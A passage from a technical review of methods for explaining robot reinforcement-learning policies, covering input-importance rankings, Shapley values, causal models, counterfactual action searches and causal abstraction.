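Yu, Yang and colleagues (2023) followed this procedure in *Identifying Important Sensory Feedback for Learning Locomotion Skills*, using a simulated A1, a robot about the size of a small dog. They trained policies for three skills: getting up after a fall, trotting, and bounding. The policies received 64 measurements in nine groups and output twelve desired joint angles, 25 times a second.

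| Group of inputs | Number of inputs | Skills for which it was a key group |
|---|---|---|
| Joint positions (angles) | 12 | all three |
| Gravity vector (which way is down, relative to the body) | 3 | all three |
| Linear velocity of the body | 3 | trotting, bounding |
| Angular velocity of the body | 3 | bounding |
| Foot positions | 12 | none |
| Position of the body | 3 | none |
| Foot contact | 4 | none |
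| Joint torques | 12 | none |
| Joint velocities | 12 | none |

At every time step $t$, Yu and colleagues computed integrated gradients with a baseline of zero. They approximated the integral with 25 points along the line and added up the absolute values for the twelve joint commands $F_j$:

$$G(x_{i,t}) = \sum_{j=1}^{12}\left|\frac{x_{i,t}}{25}\sum_{k=1}^{25}\frac{\partial F_j\big(\tfrac{k}{25}x_t\big)}{\partial x_{i,t}}\right|$$

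They then subtracted the average score from every score, set negative results to zero, and scaled the rest so that the largest was 1. They summed each input's scores over the whole motion to get its importance. For each group, they averaged the importance of its inputs and converted the result into a percentage of the total for all nine groups.

Joint positions, the gravity vector, and the body's linear and angular velocity together accounted for about 80%. The same groups ranked highest on rough ground and at gait frequencies of 1, 2 and 5 Hz. They also ranked highest when Yu and colleagues used each group's highest score instead of its sum, although the gravity vector then replaced joint positions in first place.

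The ranking changed during the motion. The gravity vector mattered most while the fallen robot was turning over, and joint positions mattered most once it was standing up. In trotting and bounding, joint positions and linear velocity alternated as the most important variables within each gait cycle. Among the joints, the rear hips, which push the robot forward, were especially important in trotting. In bounding, the front knees, which absorb the landing, mattered more than the rear knees. A single ranking for a whole episode therefore leaves out information that someone investigating a particular fall would need.

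The 80% figure depends on several choices in the calculation. Subtracting the average score and setting negative results to zero exaggerates differences. For example, if the average is 1, scores of 2, 1.1 and 0.9 become 1, 0.1 and 0. Because scores are averaged within groups, twelve joint angles count no more than three gravity components with the same scores. The zero baseline may also favor some groups over others. Velocities often pass through zero, but the A1's knees can only bend between 52.5 and 154.5 degrees, and the gravity vector always has a length of 1. Knee angles and the gravity vector are never at their baseline, so the formula always multiplies by a nonzero difference.

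The ranking also leaves out the phase vector, a clock signal that marks the current point in the gait cycle for the trotting and bounding policies. Yu and colleagues excluded it because it isn't feedback from a sensor. When they included it, it accounted for 28% of the importance in trotting and 38% in bounding, more than any of the nine groups. Its influence peaked when feet touched down or lifted off, and the robot couldn't learn a cyclic gait without it. The clock signal may explain why foot contact ranked so low, since it already indicates roughly when each foot should land.

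### Retraining with only the important inputs

Yu and colleagues then trained new policies that received only the key groups for each skill, plus the clock for the two gaits. They compared these with the original policies on five measures, such as forward velocity, body height and joint torque. On average, the new policies reached 94.7% of the original score for getting up, 99.1% for trotting and 93.7% for bounding. When a 10 kg box hit the robot, the new policies scored between 97% and 101% of the original.

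Policies trained on only the five other groups mostly failed. They reached 11.7% of the original forward-velocity score in trotting and 5.9% in bounding. Their heading score was 57.3% in both gaits, close to what a robot moving in random directions would get, because moving sideways scores 50%. For getting up, one policy trained without the key groups performed about as well as the originals, but training without those groups produced a policy that good much less often.

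These results show that the key groups are sufficient in simulation. They don't show that each one is necessary, because the comparison removed all the key groups at once. The averages are also a weak test, since a robot that stood still would score well on body height and orientation. And some of the success of the policies with fewer inputs may be due to their starting poses, which were hand-picked to be typical of the skill in their training episodes, while the original policies started from random poses.

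Later studies support parts of the ranking. In *Acrobotics* (2025), researchers trained a quadruped for an obstacle course, with a new policy for each input they left out. Every omission changed the results, but performance fell fastest without the body's linear velocity, the joint positions or the previous action. The first two were among Yu and colleagues' key groups. The previous action wasn't among their 64 inputs, so their analysis could not have ranked it. *HWC-Loco* (2025) reports integrated gradients for a humanoid's recovery policy. The top input was an encoding of the zero moment point (the point on the ground where the forces that would tip the robot over balance out), which was also missing from Yu and colleagues' inputs. The estimated velocity came second.

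Two studies from 2026 suggest that some highly ranked inputs are replaceable, because a robot may need the information they carry but not necessarily a sensor that measures it directly. The policy in *Learning Whole-Body Control for a Salamander Robot* (2026) receives its own last three actions instead of the body's linear velocity. *Blind Dexterity* (2026) describes a real humanoid that walks and withstands pushes with joint encoders as its only sensors, so it has no direct measurement of gravity or body velocity. A separate network could estimate these quantities from the policy's inputs, but both the estimates and the walking got much worse without the previous action. This makes physical sense because the difference between a joint's commanded and actual positions indicates how much load it carries.

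### Why sensitivity is not importance

The main objection to ranking inputs by sensitivity is familiar from the road-sign example, where the arrow at the first junction decided the turn but not the return. Wang and colleagues give a minimal example with two state variables and one action, all between −1 and 1, and a reward of

$$R = 100\,S_2 + a\,S_1$$

The best policy chooses $a = 1$ if $S_1$ is positive and $a = -1$ if it is negative. It ignores $S_2$, which it can't influence. If we rank the inputs by how much they affect the action, only $S_1$ matters. But choosing the wrong action never lowers the reward by more than 2 points, while $S_2$ can change it by 200.

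Something similar could have affected the quadruped ranking. During training, Yu and colleagues penalized the distance between the commanded and measured joint angles to make the motion smoother. A policy can keep this penalty low by outputting commands close to the robot's current joint angles. Its actions will then be sensitive to the joint angles whether or not that helps the robot trot. The retraining experiments are better evidence that joint positions matter, because they measure performance.

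Correlated inputs cause a different problem. Suppose a joint has two identical sensors, so that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal. The three policies below then always output the same command, and no recording of the robot could tell them apart. When both sensors read 1, the command is 2, but the credit varies widely (the baseline is zero):

| Policy | Integrated gradients for $x_1$ and $x_2$ | Command if $x_1$ is set to 0 | Command after retraining without $x_1$ |
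|---|---|---|---|
| $2x_1$ | 2 and 0 | 0 | 2 |
| $x_1 + x_2$ | 1 and 1 | 1 | 2 |
| $5x_1 - 3x_2$ | 5 and −3 | −3 | 2 |

The random weights at the start of training may affect which of these policies the robot learns. Retraining has the opposite weakness of making both sensors look useless, because a policy retrained without one can always use the other.

Real robots have such duplicates. On the A1, the positions of the feet relative to the body can be calculated from the joint angles. Foot positions therefore add no new information, and their low rank doesn't mean that a policy can do without information about where the feet are. Yu and colleagues did find similar rankings across a dozen trained policies for each gait, so credit wasn't divided randomly between joint angles and foot positions. But the division may depend more on which form of the information is easier for a network to use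 than on what trotting requires.

### Shapley values

Shapley values offer a principled way to divide credit between overlapping inputs. Let $v(C)$ be the result when the policy can see only the inputs in the set $C$. With $n$ inputs in the full set $N$, the credit for input $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(C\cup\{i\}) - v(C)\big]$$

The bracket is the gain from revealing input $i$ when the inputs in $C$ are already visible. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly those inputs come before $i$ in a random order.

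Defining $v(C)$ is difficult because a trained policy always needs all of its inputs. Beechey and colleagues average the policy's action probabilities over all the states it visits in which the visible inputs have their current values. With this definition, seeing either of the two identical sensors is as good as seeing both. If the readings average zero overall, the expected command is 0 with both sensors hidden and 2 with at least one visible, so each sensor gets a credit of 1 under all three policies.

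This removes the arbitrariness, but it gives the second sensor half the credit for the policy $2x_1$, which doesn't use that sensor. The alternative is to fill in hidden inputs as if they were independent of the visible ones. An unused input then always gets zero credit, but the three policies get different credits again, and the calculation includes impossible states in which the two sensors disagree. The second method is more useful for finding out which sensor an engineer can unplug, while the first better describes what information the policy's behavior reflects.

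The assumption about hidden inputs alone can also decide the result. Beechey and colleagues compare the car from the road-sign example, which ignores the distance, with a second car that turns right if it sees either a right arrow or a distance of ten miles. Both cars turn right when the whole sign is visible, but the arrow gets the full credit of 0.5 for the first car, while the arrow and the distance get 0.25 each for the second.

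If $v(C)$ is the policy's expected return with some inputs hidden, Shapley values measure how much each variable contributes to success. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* hides inputs either in a single state or throughout the episode. In a small grid world where the agent sees its two coordinates, the horizontal one contributed 1.43 points to the return and the vertical one 0.64. Contributions can also be negative. In a taxi simulation, knowing the destination before picking up the passenger lowered the expected return, because an agent that knows the destination but not the passenger's location is more likely to drive to the destination too early.

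These examples are small because computing exact Shapley values is as impractical for many inputs as it is for many time steps. The quadruped's 64 inputs have about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ subsets, and measuring performance for each subset takes many episodes. Treating each of the nine groups as one input would reduce the number of subsets to 512. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead samples subsets, using the formula's weights as the probabilities.

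### Following a change through a causal model

Hiding an input changes what the policy knows, but an engineer may want to know what would happen if the world itself were different. If a robot's knee were bent further, its foot would also be somewhere else. Gradients ignore this connection, since they change one input and hold all the others fixed. Wang and colleagues include it by changing the variable in a structural causal model:

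1. Draw a graph with an arrow from each variable to those that it directly affects, including variables at the next time step.
2. Use recorded episodes to learn a function for each variable, assuming that noise is simply added to the function's output.
3. For the moment to be explained, calculate the noise as the difference between the recorded value and the function's output.
4. Add a small amount $\delta$ to one state variable, keep the noise as it was, and recalculate everything that depends on that variable, including the action.

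The importance of state variable $i$ at time $t$ is the resulting change in the action, divided by the size of the perturbation:

$$w_t^{(i)} = \frac{\left|A_t\big(S_t^{(i)} = s_t^{(i)} + \delta\big) - a_t\right|}{\delta}$$

Here $a_t$ is the recorded action and $A_t(\cdot)$ is the action the model gives after the change. Wang and colleagues average the results for a positive and a negative $\delta$. They measure the influence of the past by chaining copies of the graph together, changing a variable at an earlier step, and following the effect forward to the current action. They also recommend a variant that replaces the action with its action value, as a supplement mainly for policies with a few discrete actions, where a small change in the state often doesn't change the action.

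In one of their simulations, a car has to reach an obstacle as fast as possible and stop just in front of it. The state is the car's velocity $V$, its distance $X$ from the start and its distance $D$ to the obstacle. The policy accelerates fully until $D$ shrinks to the braking distance from top speed, then brakes fully. (The printed formula reverses these two cases.) The policy never uses $X$, so an ordinary saliency map gives $X$ zero importance throughout.

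In the causal model, an arrow runs from $X$ to $D$ because moving the car forward brings it closer to the obstacle. Far from the braking point, adding $\delta$ to $X$ has no effect on the action. Near that point, the same change makes $D$ short enough to trigger the brakes. The importance of $X$ therefore rises from zero to a peak of 0.502 between steps 303 and 322, when the car switches from accelerating to braking, and $D$ has the same peak. The peak's exact value means little because a larger $\delta$ lowers it and lengthens the period of nonzero importance. But the timing is informative, and it shows both which variable matters and when, two questions that gradients and critical-state methods treat separately.

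Whether $X$ should get this credit is debatable. If the sensor for $X$ broke, the car would drive exactly as before. The zero from the saliency map is therefore correct for choosing sensors, while Wang and colleagues' result is correct for working out what the car would have done a few meters further on.

The result also depends heavily on the graph. In this model, the previous step's $X$ has the same peak importance as the current step's $X$, but the previous step's $D$ has none. $X$ and $D$ always add up to the same total, so each determines the other. Their importance differs only because the graph treats $X$ as the cause and $D$ as a by-product. If the arrow ran from $D$ to $X$ instead, changing $X$ would no longer affect the brakes, and the importance of $X$ would drop to zero.

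Wang and colleagues assume that the graph is known, either from background knowledge or from an algorithm that infers it from data. Drawing it by hand would be laborious but perhaps feasible for the 22 state variables of the table tennis arm, but they acknowledge that their models may struggle with camera images. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2023) instead derives the graph from the mathematical description of the decision problem. This avoids guessing, but it requires a complete description, which is hard to obtain for a robot that touches things. In the paper's study, 189 participants preferred these explanations of a simulated car's behavior to older kinds, though this preference does not show that the explanations are accurate.

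How much the causal model adds depends on the task. Wang and colleagues also applied it to Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft with eight state variables must land on a pad. The spacecraft's angle and sideways speed mattered most early in the fall, its vertical speed became more important as it approached the ground, and its horizontal position and speed stood out at touchdown. An ordinary saliency map gave similar results except for position and angle, which in the causal graph also affect whether the legs touch the ground.

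### Changing one variable and checking for success

Wang and colleagues' default measure still concerns the action. In *Causal Reasoning in Simulation for Structure and Transfer Learning*, Lee, Zhao and colleagues (2021) test directly whether variables affect success. Their method, CREST, is meant for choosing a policy's inputs before training. It deals with context variables, such as the position and color of each block on a table, which describe the scene at the start of the task.

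CREST begins with one randomly chosen scene and searches for controller settings that solve the task there. It then changes a single context variable and runs the same settings again in a simulator. If the robot fails, the variable is relevant, because a general policy would have to adjust to it. If the robot still succeeds, CREST discards the variable. CREST then runs a second round of tests to find which controller settings have to change in response to each relevant variable.

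In one task, a robot arm had to stack one block on another, with eight more blocks present as distractions. Seven numbers described each of the ten blocks, which made 70 inputs. CREST kept five: the two horizontal coordinates of each of the two blocks to be stacked, and the height of the lower one. It also found that this height affected only how far the arm should move vertically. In a second task, opening a crate, it reduced 80 inputs to six.

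Lee and colleagues then trained three kinds of policy in simulation and ran each ten times on a real arm. One received all 70 inputs, another received the five relevant ones, and the third also used a separate small network for each controller setting, with only the inputs relevant to that setting:

| Policy | Runs that met the reward threshold | Runs that stacked the block |
|---|---|---|
| All 70 inputs | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
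| Five relevant inputs | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Five relevant inputs, separate networks | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The threshold allowed an error of about half a block's width, which is evidently sometimes too large for stacking. Leaving out irrelevant inputs clearly helped, but the trained policies still had room for improvement, since a controller with the correct solution built in stacked the block every time.

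A further experiment in simulation suggests why. Lee and colleagues trained policies with blocks in half of the possible colors and tested them with the other half. Color doesn't affect stacking, but none of the ten policies with all 70 inputs worked on the new colors without further training, whereas four worked when the colors stayed the same. Six of the policies with five inputs still worked on the new colors, as did nine of those with separate networks. The policies with all 70 inputs had evidently become sensitive to color. A saliency map could have revealed this sensitivity, but only testing whether policies succeed can show that a good policy doesn't need it.

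CREST's tests show which variables affect which settings, so nobody has to draw a causal graph. CREST assumes that the simulator includes every relevant variable, that it is accurate enough to show which variables are relevant, and that each variable can change independently of the others. The last assumption is reasonable for a block's color and position, but not for a robot's joint angles and foot positions. Changing one variable at a time can also miss variables that matter only together, as with the robot's two chances to grasp a cup. Trying several starting scenes would reduce this risk.

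The method was also not designed to explain an existing policy. It tests fixed settings for one scene, so a variable counts as relevant even if a trained policy would easily adjust to it. An engineer could adapt the test by running a trained policy twice from the same start, changing one variable in the second run, and comparing the returns. For the table tennis arm, the second run could launch the ball slightly higher in simulation. If the arm adjusted its stroke and still hit the target, the ball's height would affect the action but not the return.

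## Why does knowing when a variable matters not show which values are good?

Launching the ball slightly higher in a second run would show whether its height affects the return, but not which heights the arm handles well. Even a perfect ranking of time steps and state variables would not identify those heights.

For a small example, let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the angle of one joint at two time steps, and let the return be

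$$R = 0.1\,x_1 - (x_2 - 0.5)^2$$

Across episodes, the two angles vary independently and follow normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means of 0 for $x_1$ and 0.5 for $x_2$. (The angles of a real joint at nearby time steps would be correlated, but independence keeps the arithmetic simple.) Raising $x_1$ always helps a little. The best value of $x_2$ is 0.5, and moving away from it in either direction hurts performance considerably.

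### A linear fit and a share of variance

The simplest summary of many such episodes is a linear fit, which gives each variable one weight. With enough data, $x_1$ gets the weight 0.1 and $x_2$ gets 0. Angles above and below 0.5 are equally common and lower the return equally, so their effects on the slope cancel. An engineer who ranked the variables by weight would work on $x_1$ and ignore $x_2$, although this fit accounts for only 0.5% of the variance in the return. Kekić and colleagues extended an earlier linear method to nonlinear functions because linear ones can't adequately capture many relationships in reinforcement learning.

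Variance-based sensitivity analysis does detect $x_2$. Its basic measure is the first-order Sobol index:

$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[R \mid x_i]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)}$$

To compute the numerator, one fixes $x_i$ at some value, averages the return over everything else, repeats this for many values of $x_i$, and takes the variance of the averages. For $x_1$, the average return is $0.1x_1 - 1$, with variance 0.01. For $x_2$, it is $-(x_2-0.5)^2$, with variance 2. The total variance is 2.01, so $x_2$ accounts for about 99.5% of it.

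The index finds the right time step, but it would be exactly the same if the return were $0.1x_1 + (x_2-0.5)^2$, which would make 0.5 the worst angle instead of the best. Because a variance has no sign, an engineer can't use the index to decide whether to hold the joint at 0.5 or keep it away from there. That decision requires the curve of expected return against $x_2$, which peaks at 0.5 for the original return.

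| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Weight in a linear fit | 0.1 | 0 |
| Share of variance | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| Best value | as high as possible | 0.5 |

A linear fit can sometimes show in which direction a variable should change. If a policy always kept $x_2$ near 1.5, the slope there would be $-2(1.5-0.5) = -2$, and a linear fit would correctly show that the angle should be lower, but not how much lower. Reducing the angle by 1 gives the best return, but reducing it by 2 brings the return back to where it started.

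For the same policy, the Sobol index also depends on how much $x_2$ varies. If $x_2$ varies around 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, its share of the variance is about 80%. With a standard deviation of 0.01, its share is only 4%, although correcting the angle would still raise the return by a full point. A robot that makes the same mistake every time produces little variance. A low index therefore means that a variable explains few of the differences between the recorded episodes, and its values may still be bad.

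First-order indices also miss variables that matter only in combination. *Look at the Variance!* (2021) describes the usual remedy, the total Sobol index, which includes all interactions with other variables. Suppose that $R = x_1x_2$ and both angles have mean zero. The curve of expected return is then flat at 0 for each variable, because a positive $x_2$ is good if $x_1$ is positive and bad if it is negative. Both first-order indices are therefore 0, while both total indices are 1. In such cases, a useful answer has to give the combinations of values that are good.

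Sobol indices can also describe a policy's actions instead of its return. *Prediction of Extreme Events in Multiscale Simulations of Geophysical Turbulence* (2026) uses them this way for a network trained by reinforcement learning.

### Locating and valuing

An explanation can identify the time steps or variables on which the outcome depends, or it can show which of their values lead to a better outcome. StateMask, Sobol indices and CREST all do the first. The signed gradient of the return falls between the two, because it shows which direction of change improves the return, but only for small changes.

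Knowing when a variable matters helps an engineer decide which seconds of a recording to inspect, which sensor to calibrate, or which part of the motion to practice more in training. Finding out which values are good shows the engineer what to change, but it usually takes more data because estimating a curve requires enough episodes at each of many values.

Even a correct list of causes may not show how to prevent a failure. Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, study a simulated car that crashes on a track with obstacles. They look for a minimal set of obstacles that causes the crash when added to an empty track, and a minimal set that changes the outcome when removed from the full track. In their example, obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to cause the crash. Removing obstacle 3 doesn't prevent it,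 because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 are also enough. Removing 1 and 3 together does prevent it, but those two alone would not cause it.

Naming the obstacles to remove also specifies the change, because an obstacle is either present or absent. A joint angle can take a range of other values, so a method has to search through them.

### The nearest setting that would have succeeded

Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro (2022), in *Why did I fail?*, search for the smallest change that would have turned one particular failure into a success. In their main task, a robot drops one 5 cm cube onto another. The procedure is as follows:

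1. Simulate 20,000 drops with random horizontal offsets, drop heights and cube colors, and record whether the upper cube stays on top.
2. Divide each continuous variable into intervals: five for each of the two offsets and seven for the height.
3. Learn a Bayesian network from the data. This is a graph with arrows between variables and a table giving the probability of each variable's values for every combination of its direct causes.
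4. After a failure, look up the intervals of the failed attempt.
5. Try all settings that differ by one interval change, then all that differ by two, and so on. Stop at the first whose predicted probability of success exceeds a threshold, here 80%. This is a breadth-first search.
6. Report the difference between the failed setting and the one found.

The simulator sets the offsets and heights at random, so they are associated with success because they affect it, not because of a hidden common cause. In the learned network, arrows run from both offsets and the height to success, and none run from the colors.

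In one example, the cube is 2 cm off center and falls from 8 cm, with a predicted success probability of zero. The nearest success has a smaller offset and a height between 3.2 and 4.5 cm, with a probability of 85%. The resulting explanation, that the robot dropped the cube from too high and too far to the front, shows both which variables matter and which values are good, since it identifies two of the five variables and gives a range for each.

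Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro then tested the network's predictions on two real robots, with 180 drops each. The predicted and measured probabilities agreed to 71% on one robot and 69% on the other, and to 72% in a second task, dropping a ball into a plate, bowl or glass. These figures measure agreement between probabilities, not the share of explanations that were correct. Real stacks began to fail at drop heights of around 2 or 3.5 cm, lower than in the simulation, so a robot that followed the recommendation of 3.2 to 4.5 cm might still drop the cube from too high.

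In a second paper, *A Causal-based Approach to Explain, Predict and Prevent Failures in Robotic Tasks*, Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro (2022) apply the same search before the robot acts. If the predicted chance of success is too low, the program moves each problematic variable to the middle of the nearest successful interval. In 40,000 simulated drops of one cube, this reduced the failure rate from 74% to 1.9%. The program also corrected many drops that would have succeeded anyway, because the network predicted failure for 42% of them.

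The search clearly found good values, but this is weaker evidence that it identified what was wrong with each drop. A rule that always centered the cube and released it low would presumably also prevent nearly all of these failures, without explaining any of them.

Towers of three additional cubes are harder because an early error may have no visible effect until later. Without corrections, 81% of the simulated towers failed. A network covering all three drops, trained on 800,000 towers, reduced this to 20%. Applying a one-cube network three times did slightly better, at 18%, with a twentieth of the data.

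The three-cube network is more useful for explaining delayed failures. In one test on a real robot, each cube was 1 cm too far to the right of the one below, and the tower fell at the third cube in all three trials. The one-cube network predicted no problem with any single drop. The three-cube network indicated that the first cube was too far to the right, and with that cube corrected, all three trials succeeded. Moving the first cube also moves the two above it, so centering it reduces the average displacement of the three cubes from 2 cm to 1 cm. Centering only the second cube would reduce it to 1.3 cm, which might also have been enough.

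The simulated drops involve no robot, only cubes released at chosen positions, so none of this explains a learned policy yet. The method can show that a cube was too far to the right, but not which input led a controller to put it there.

### The smallest change of actions

For a robot that acts over many time steps, one can ask which actions it should have taken instead. Saulières counts six works that compare an agent's actions with such an alternative sequence. Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, look for the sequence $a'_0, \ldots, a'_{T-1}$ with the highest return that differs from the recorded one in at most $k$ actions:

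$$\max_{a'}\ \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} R(s'_t, a'_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \mathbb{1}[a'_t \neq a_t] \leq k$$

The new states $s'_t$ must be those that would have occurred in this episode with the same random noise. The method therefore infers the noise from the recording and keeps it when recalculating the states, as in Wang and colleagues' causal model.

The recording alone may not determine what would have happened under a different action. Suppose a cup slips half the time with a fast grip and half the time with a slow one. The same cups might slip with either grip, so a slow grip would not have saved a cup that slipped with a fast one. Or the cups that slip with a fast grip might be exactly those that hold with a slow one, so a slow grip would have saved every cup that slipped. Experiments can't distinguish these possibilities, because half the cups slip with each grip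 in both cases and nobody can try both grips on the same cup at the same moment. Tsirtsis and colleagues choose a causal model in which the recorded outcome recurs unless the new action makes it relatively less likely. Under that assumption, a cup that slipped with the fast grip would also have slipped with the slow one. They acknowledge that the usefulness of their explanations depends crucially on this choice.

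Dynamic programming finds the best sequence efficiently when the number of states is limited. It works backwards from the last step and stores the best return still achievable for every state and every number of remaining changes. Robot states are continuous, so there are too many to list. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2023), in *Finding Counterfactually Optimal Action Sequences in Continuous State Spaces*, prove that the problem is NP-hard for continuous states, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. They use A* search, which explores the most promising sequences first, using an upper limit on what each could still achieve.

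They tested it on hospital records of sepsis patients, with 25 possible treatments per step. Changing up to three of twelve treatments allows more than three million sequences, but the search took only about as much work as checking 7,400 of them. Changing three actions in a 95-step table tennis stroke would allow about 1.9 billion sequences, even if the arm had only 25 possible commands per step.

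*ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) avoids having to infer the noise by replaying failures in a simulator with the same random events. An evolutionary algorithm starts from slightly altered copies of the last few actions, then repeatedly combines and mutates the best ones. Every solution must prevent the failure, and the algorithm favors those that change few actions, change them only slightly, change recent ones, and still work if random events turn out differently. These goals can conflict, so the algorithm returns several solutions.

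For a simulated car on a highway, ACTER prevented 89% of 247 crashes by changing some of the last five actions. Gajcin and Dusparic also tested a method that only locates a critical moment. It picked one action using the HIGHLIGHTS measure, the gap between the best and worst action values, and tried random replacements for it. This prevented only 23% of the crashes. The comparison favors ACTER, which may change several actions, but it shows that one can find a critical moment without knowing which action would prevent the crash. On average, ACTER's corrections also worked in 85% of cases when the other cars behaved differently. In a second task, growing a tomato plant, ACTER prevented all 62 failures. However, the reported score for working in other weather is zero for every method, so those corrections may apply only to the original episodes.

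### How the choice of distance affects the answer

Which success is nearest to a failed attempt depends on how distance is measured. In the two-angle example, suppose a return of at least −0.25 counts as a success, and a failed attempt has $x_1 = 0$, $x_2 = 1.5$ and a return of −1. Either lowering $x_2$ by 0.5 or raising $x_1$ by 7.5 would make it a success. Lowering $x_2$ gives a much nearer success if distance is the size of the change, but the two are equally near if distance is the number of variables changed, even though an $x_1$ of 7.5 almost never occurs.

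The nearest successful value, here $x_2 = 1$, is also not the best one, because it is at the edge of the successful range from 0 to 1, where a slight disturbance would cause another failure. This is a good reason to require a high probability of success, as Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro do, or to test corrections under different conditions, as Gajcin and Dusparic do.

Ties also occur in practice. In another cube example, the cube was 1.5 cm off center and fell from 5 cm. Either a lower drop or a smaller offset would have been enough, and each required one interval change. The program reported that the drop was too high, but only because of the order in which it tried the variables.

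For continuous actions, counting changes makes little sense because nearly every action will differ slightly. Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, instead add up the relative changes:

$$D = \sum_t \frac{|a_t - a'_t|}{|a_t| + \delta}$$

where $\delta$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. If $\delta$ is negligible, changing an action from 1 to 1.1 costs 0.1, but changing it from 0.01 to 0.11 costs 10. The measure therefore favors corrections at moments when the controller was already pushing hard, even if a gentle push at a quiet moment would have prevented the failure.

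Dong and colleagues train a new policy to find sequences that have a higher return and are a small distance from the original. In Lunar Lander, the new policy found a better sequence for 81% of the 20-step test trajectories, compared with 61% for running the original policy again. The high baseline shows how easy it is to beat a single recorded attempt, and a higher return doesn't necessarily mean a safe landing. The method also doesn't hold random events fixed, so some of the improvements could be due to luck.

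### Successes that the robot could not have reached

A robot cannot always reach a successful state, even one similar to the state in which it failed. Gajcin and Dusparic describe a car that would not have crashed if it had been in the left lane, but another vehicle blocked it from moving there. It could have moved to the right lane. A method that only compares states would rate the two alternatives equally. Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro's search has the same weakness. After one missed drop, it gave the explanation that the plate was too small, but the robot could not change the plate's size.

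Searching over actions solves this problem because every alternative starts from a state the robot was actually in. But sometimes no action would have helped, such as when the ball gun fires a ball beyond the arm's reach. *WhatIf* (2026) proposes a measure for robot manipulation that distinguishes these failures from avoidable ones. It estimates the physical conditions of a failed attempt, searches for the best action under those conditions, and calculates how much better that action would have been. If the difference is zero, no action could have avoided the failure. For the next attempt, the method keeps its estimates of lasting properties such as mass and friction but draws new random disturbances, because the action that would have worked last time may not be the best one now.

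### From one failure to the next

Knowing how to fix past failures may not help people fix new ones. Gajcin and Dusparic showed ten crashes to each of 60 participants. One group learned which action to change and what to do instead, while the other learned only which action to change. Both groups then tried to correct nine new crashes without explanations. The first group succeeded in 17.0% of cases and the second in 18.5%, a difference that was not significant. But the first group was significantly more confident that it understood the car.

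One difficulty is that individual corrections can seem to contradict each other. In the two-angle example, the angle should decrease in an attempt with $x_2 = 1.5$ and increase in one with $x_2 = -0.5$. Each correction is right for its own episode, but their average is zero, so it suggests no change, just like the linear fit. We can see that both corrections move the angle towards 0.5 only by looking at many episodes together and keeping track of each one's starting angle.

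## How does causal abstraction reduce many episodes to one cause of success?

Causal abstraction replaces a detailed causal model with a smaller one that responds to interventions in the same way. For the table tennis arm, the detailed model contains every state variable, action and reward at every time step. The smaller model can have just two variables: the return and its cause, a single number computed from the states and actions. An engineer can then see which states and actions raise that number across all the recorded episodes. Finding the right number is hard because many summaries of a system don't behave like causes.

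### When a summary behaves like a cause

*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from medicine. Researchers once treated total blood cholesterol as a cause of heart disease and assigned patients to diets that raised or lowered it. Some experiments found that a higher total increased heart disease, while others found the opposite. The total combines LDL cholesterol, which is harmful according to the current consensus, with HDL cholesterol, which is protective. Two diets can raise the total equally but have opposite effects on heart disease, so raising total cholesterol has no definite effect.

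Total muscle pressure would be an equally bad summary for the table tennis arm, since the same increase could swing the arm forwards or backwards, depending on which muscle receives it. But some totals are good summaries. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that in a simple linear model, one can replace a group of causes by their average if each has the same total effect on the outcomes. It then doesn't matter which of them an intervention raises.

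They call a summary that passes this kind of test an exact transformation. The condition is

$$\tau_{\#}\big[P_L^{(i)}\big] = P_H^{(\omega(i))} \quad \text{for every intervention } i \text{ in a chosen set } I$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- $L$ is the detailed, low-level model, and $H$ is the smaller, high-level model.
- $P_L^{(i)}$ is the probability distribution of the low-level variables under the intervention $i$.
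- $\tau$ (tau) is a function that computes the high-level variables from the low-level ones. $\tau_{\#}[\cdot]$ is the distribution that results from applying $\tau$ to every sample.
- $\omega$ (omega) is a function that translates each low-level intervention into a high-level one, and $P_H^{(\omega(i))}$ is the distribution of the high-level variables under that translated intervention.

The left-hand side is the distribution obtained by intervening in the detailed model and then summarizing the result, while the right-hand side is obtained by summarizing first and then intervening in the small model. Interventional consistency requires these two distributions to be the same. Every high-level intervention must also have at least one low-level counterpart, so the small model can't include interventions that nobody could carry out. According to the survey *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability*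 (2024), the theory of causal abstraction builds on this definition.

Whether a summary passes depends on the set $I$. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, describe an election with 99 voters in which a campaign can run either or both of two advertisements. The voters belong to three groups, and members of each group respond to the advertisements in the same way. If the advertisements are the only interventions, a smaller model can replace the individual votes with three group totals. If someone can also change voter 3's vote, there is no obvious way to translate that into a change in a group total. Similarly, an abstraction that holds for small pushes on a robot's actions may not hold when a sensor breaks.

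Beckers and Halpern argue that exact transformations are too permissive, because two models that differ in important ways can still satisfy the definition. The definition only compares distributions, so a convenient choice of noise can hide a difference. It also lets $\omega$ be chosen separately, which can disguise differences between the interventions available at the two levels. Rubenstein and colleagues themselves give an example of a bad $\omega$. If two variables always cancel, their sum is 0 without any intervention, so $\omega$ could translate "do nothing" into "force the sum to be 0" and the distributions would still match. They exclude such cases by requiring $\omega$ to preserve order, so that if one intervention extends another, its translation must equal or extend the other's translation.

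Beckers and Halpern instead propose a series of stricter definitions. In the strictest, constructive abstraction, $\tau$ determines $\omega$, and the low-level variables fall into separate groups, one for each high-level variable.

### Learning a cause for a chosen outcome

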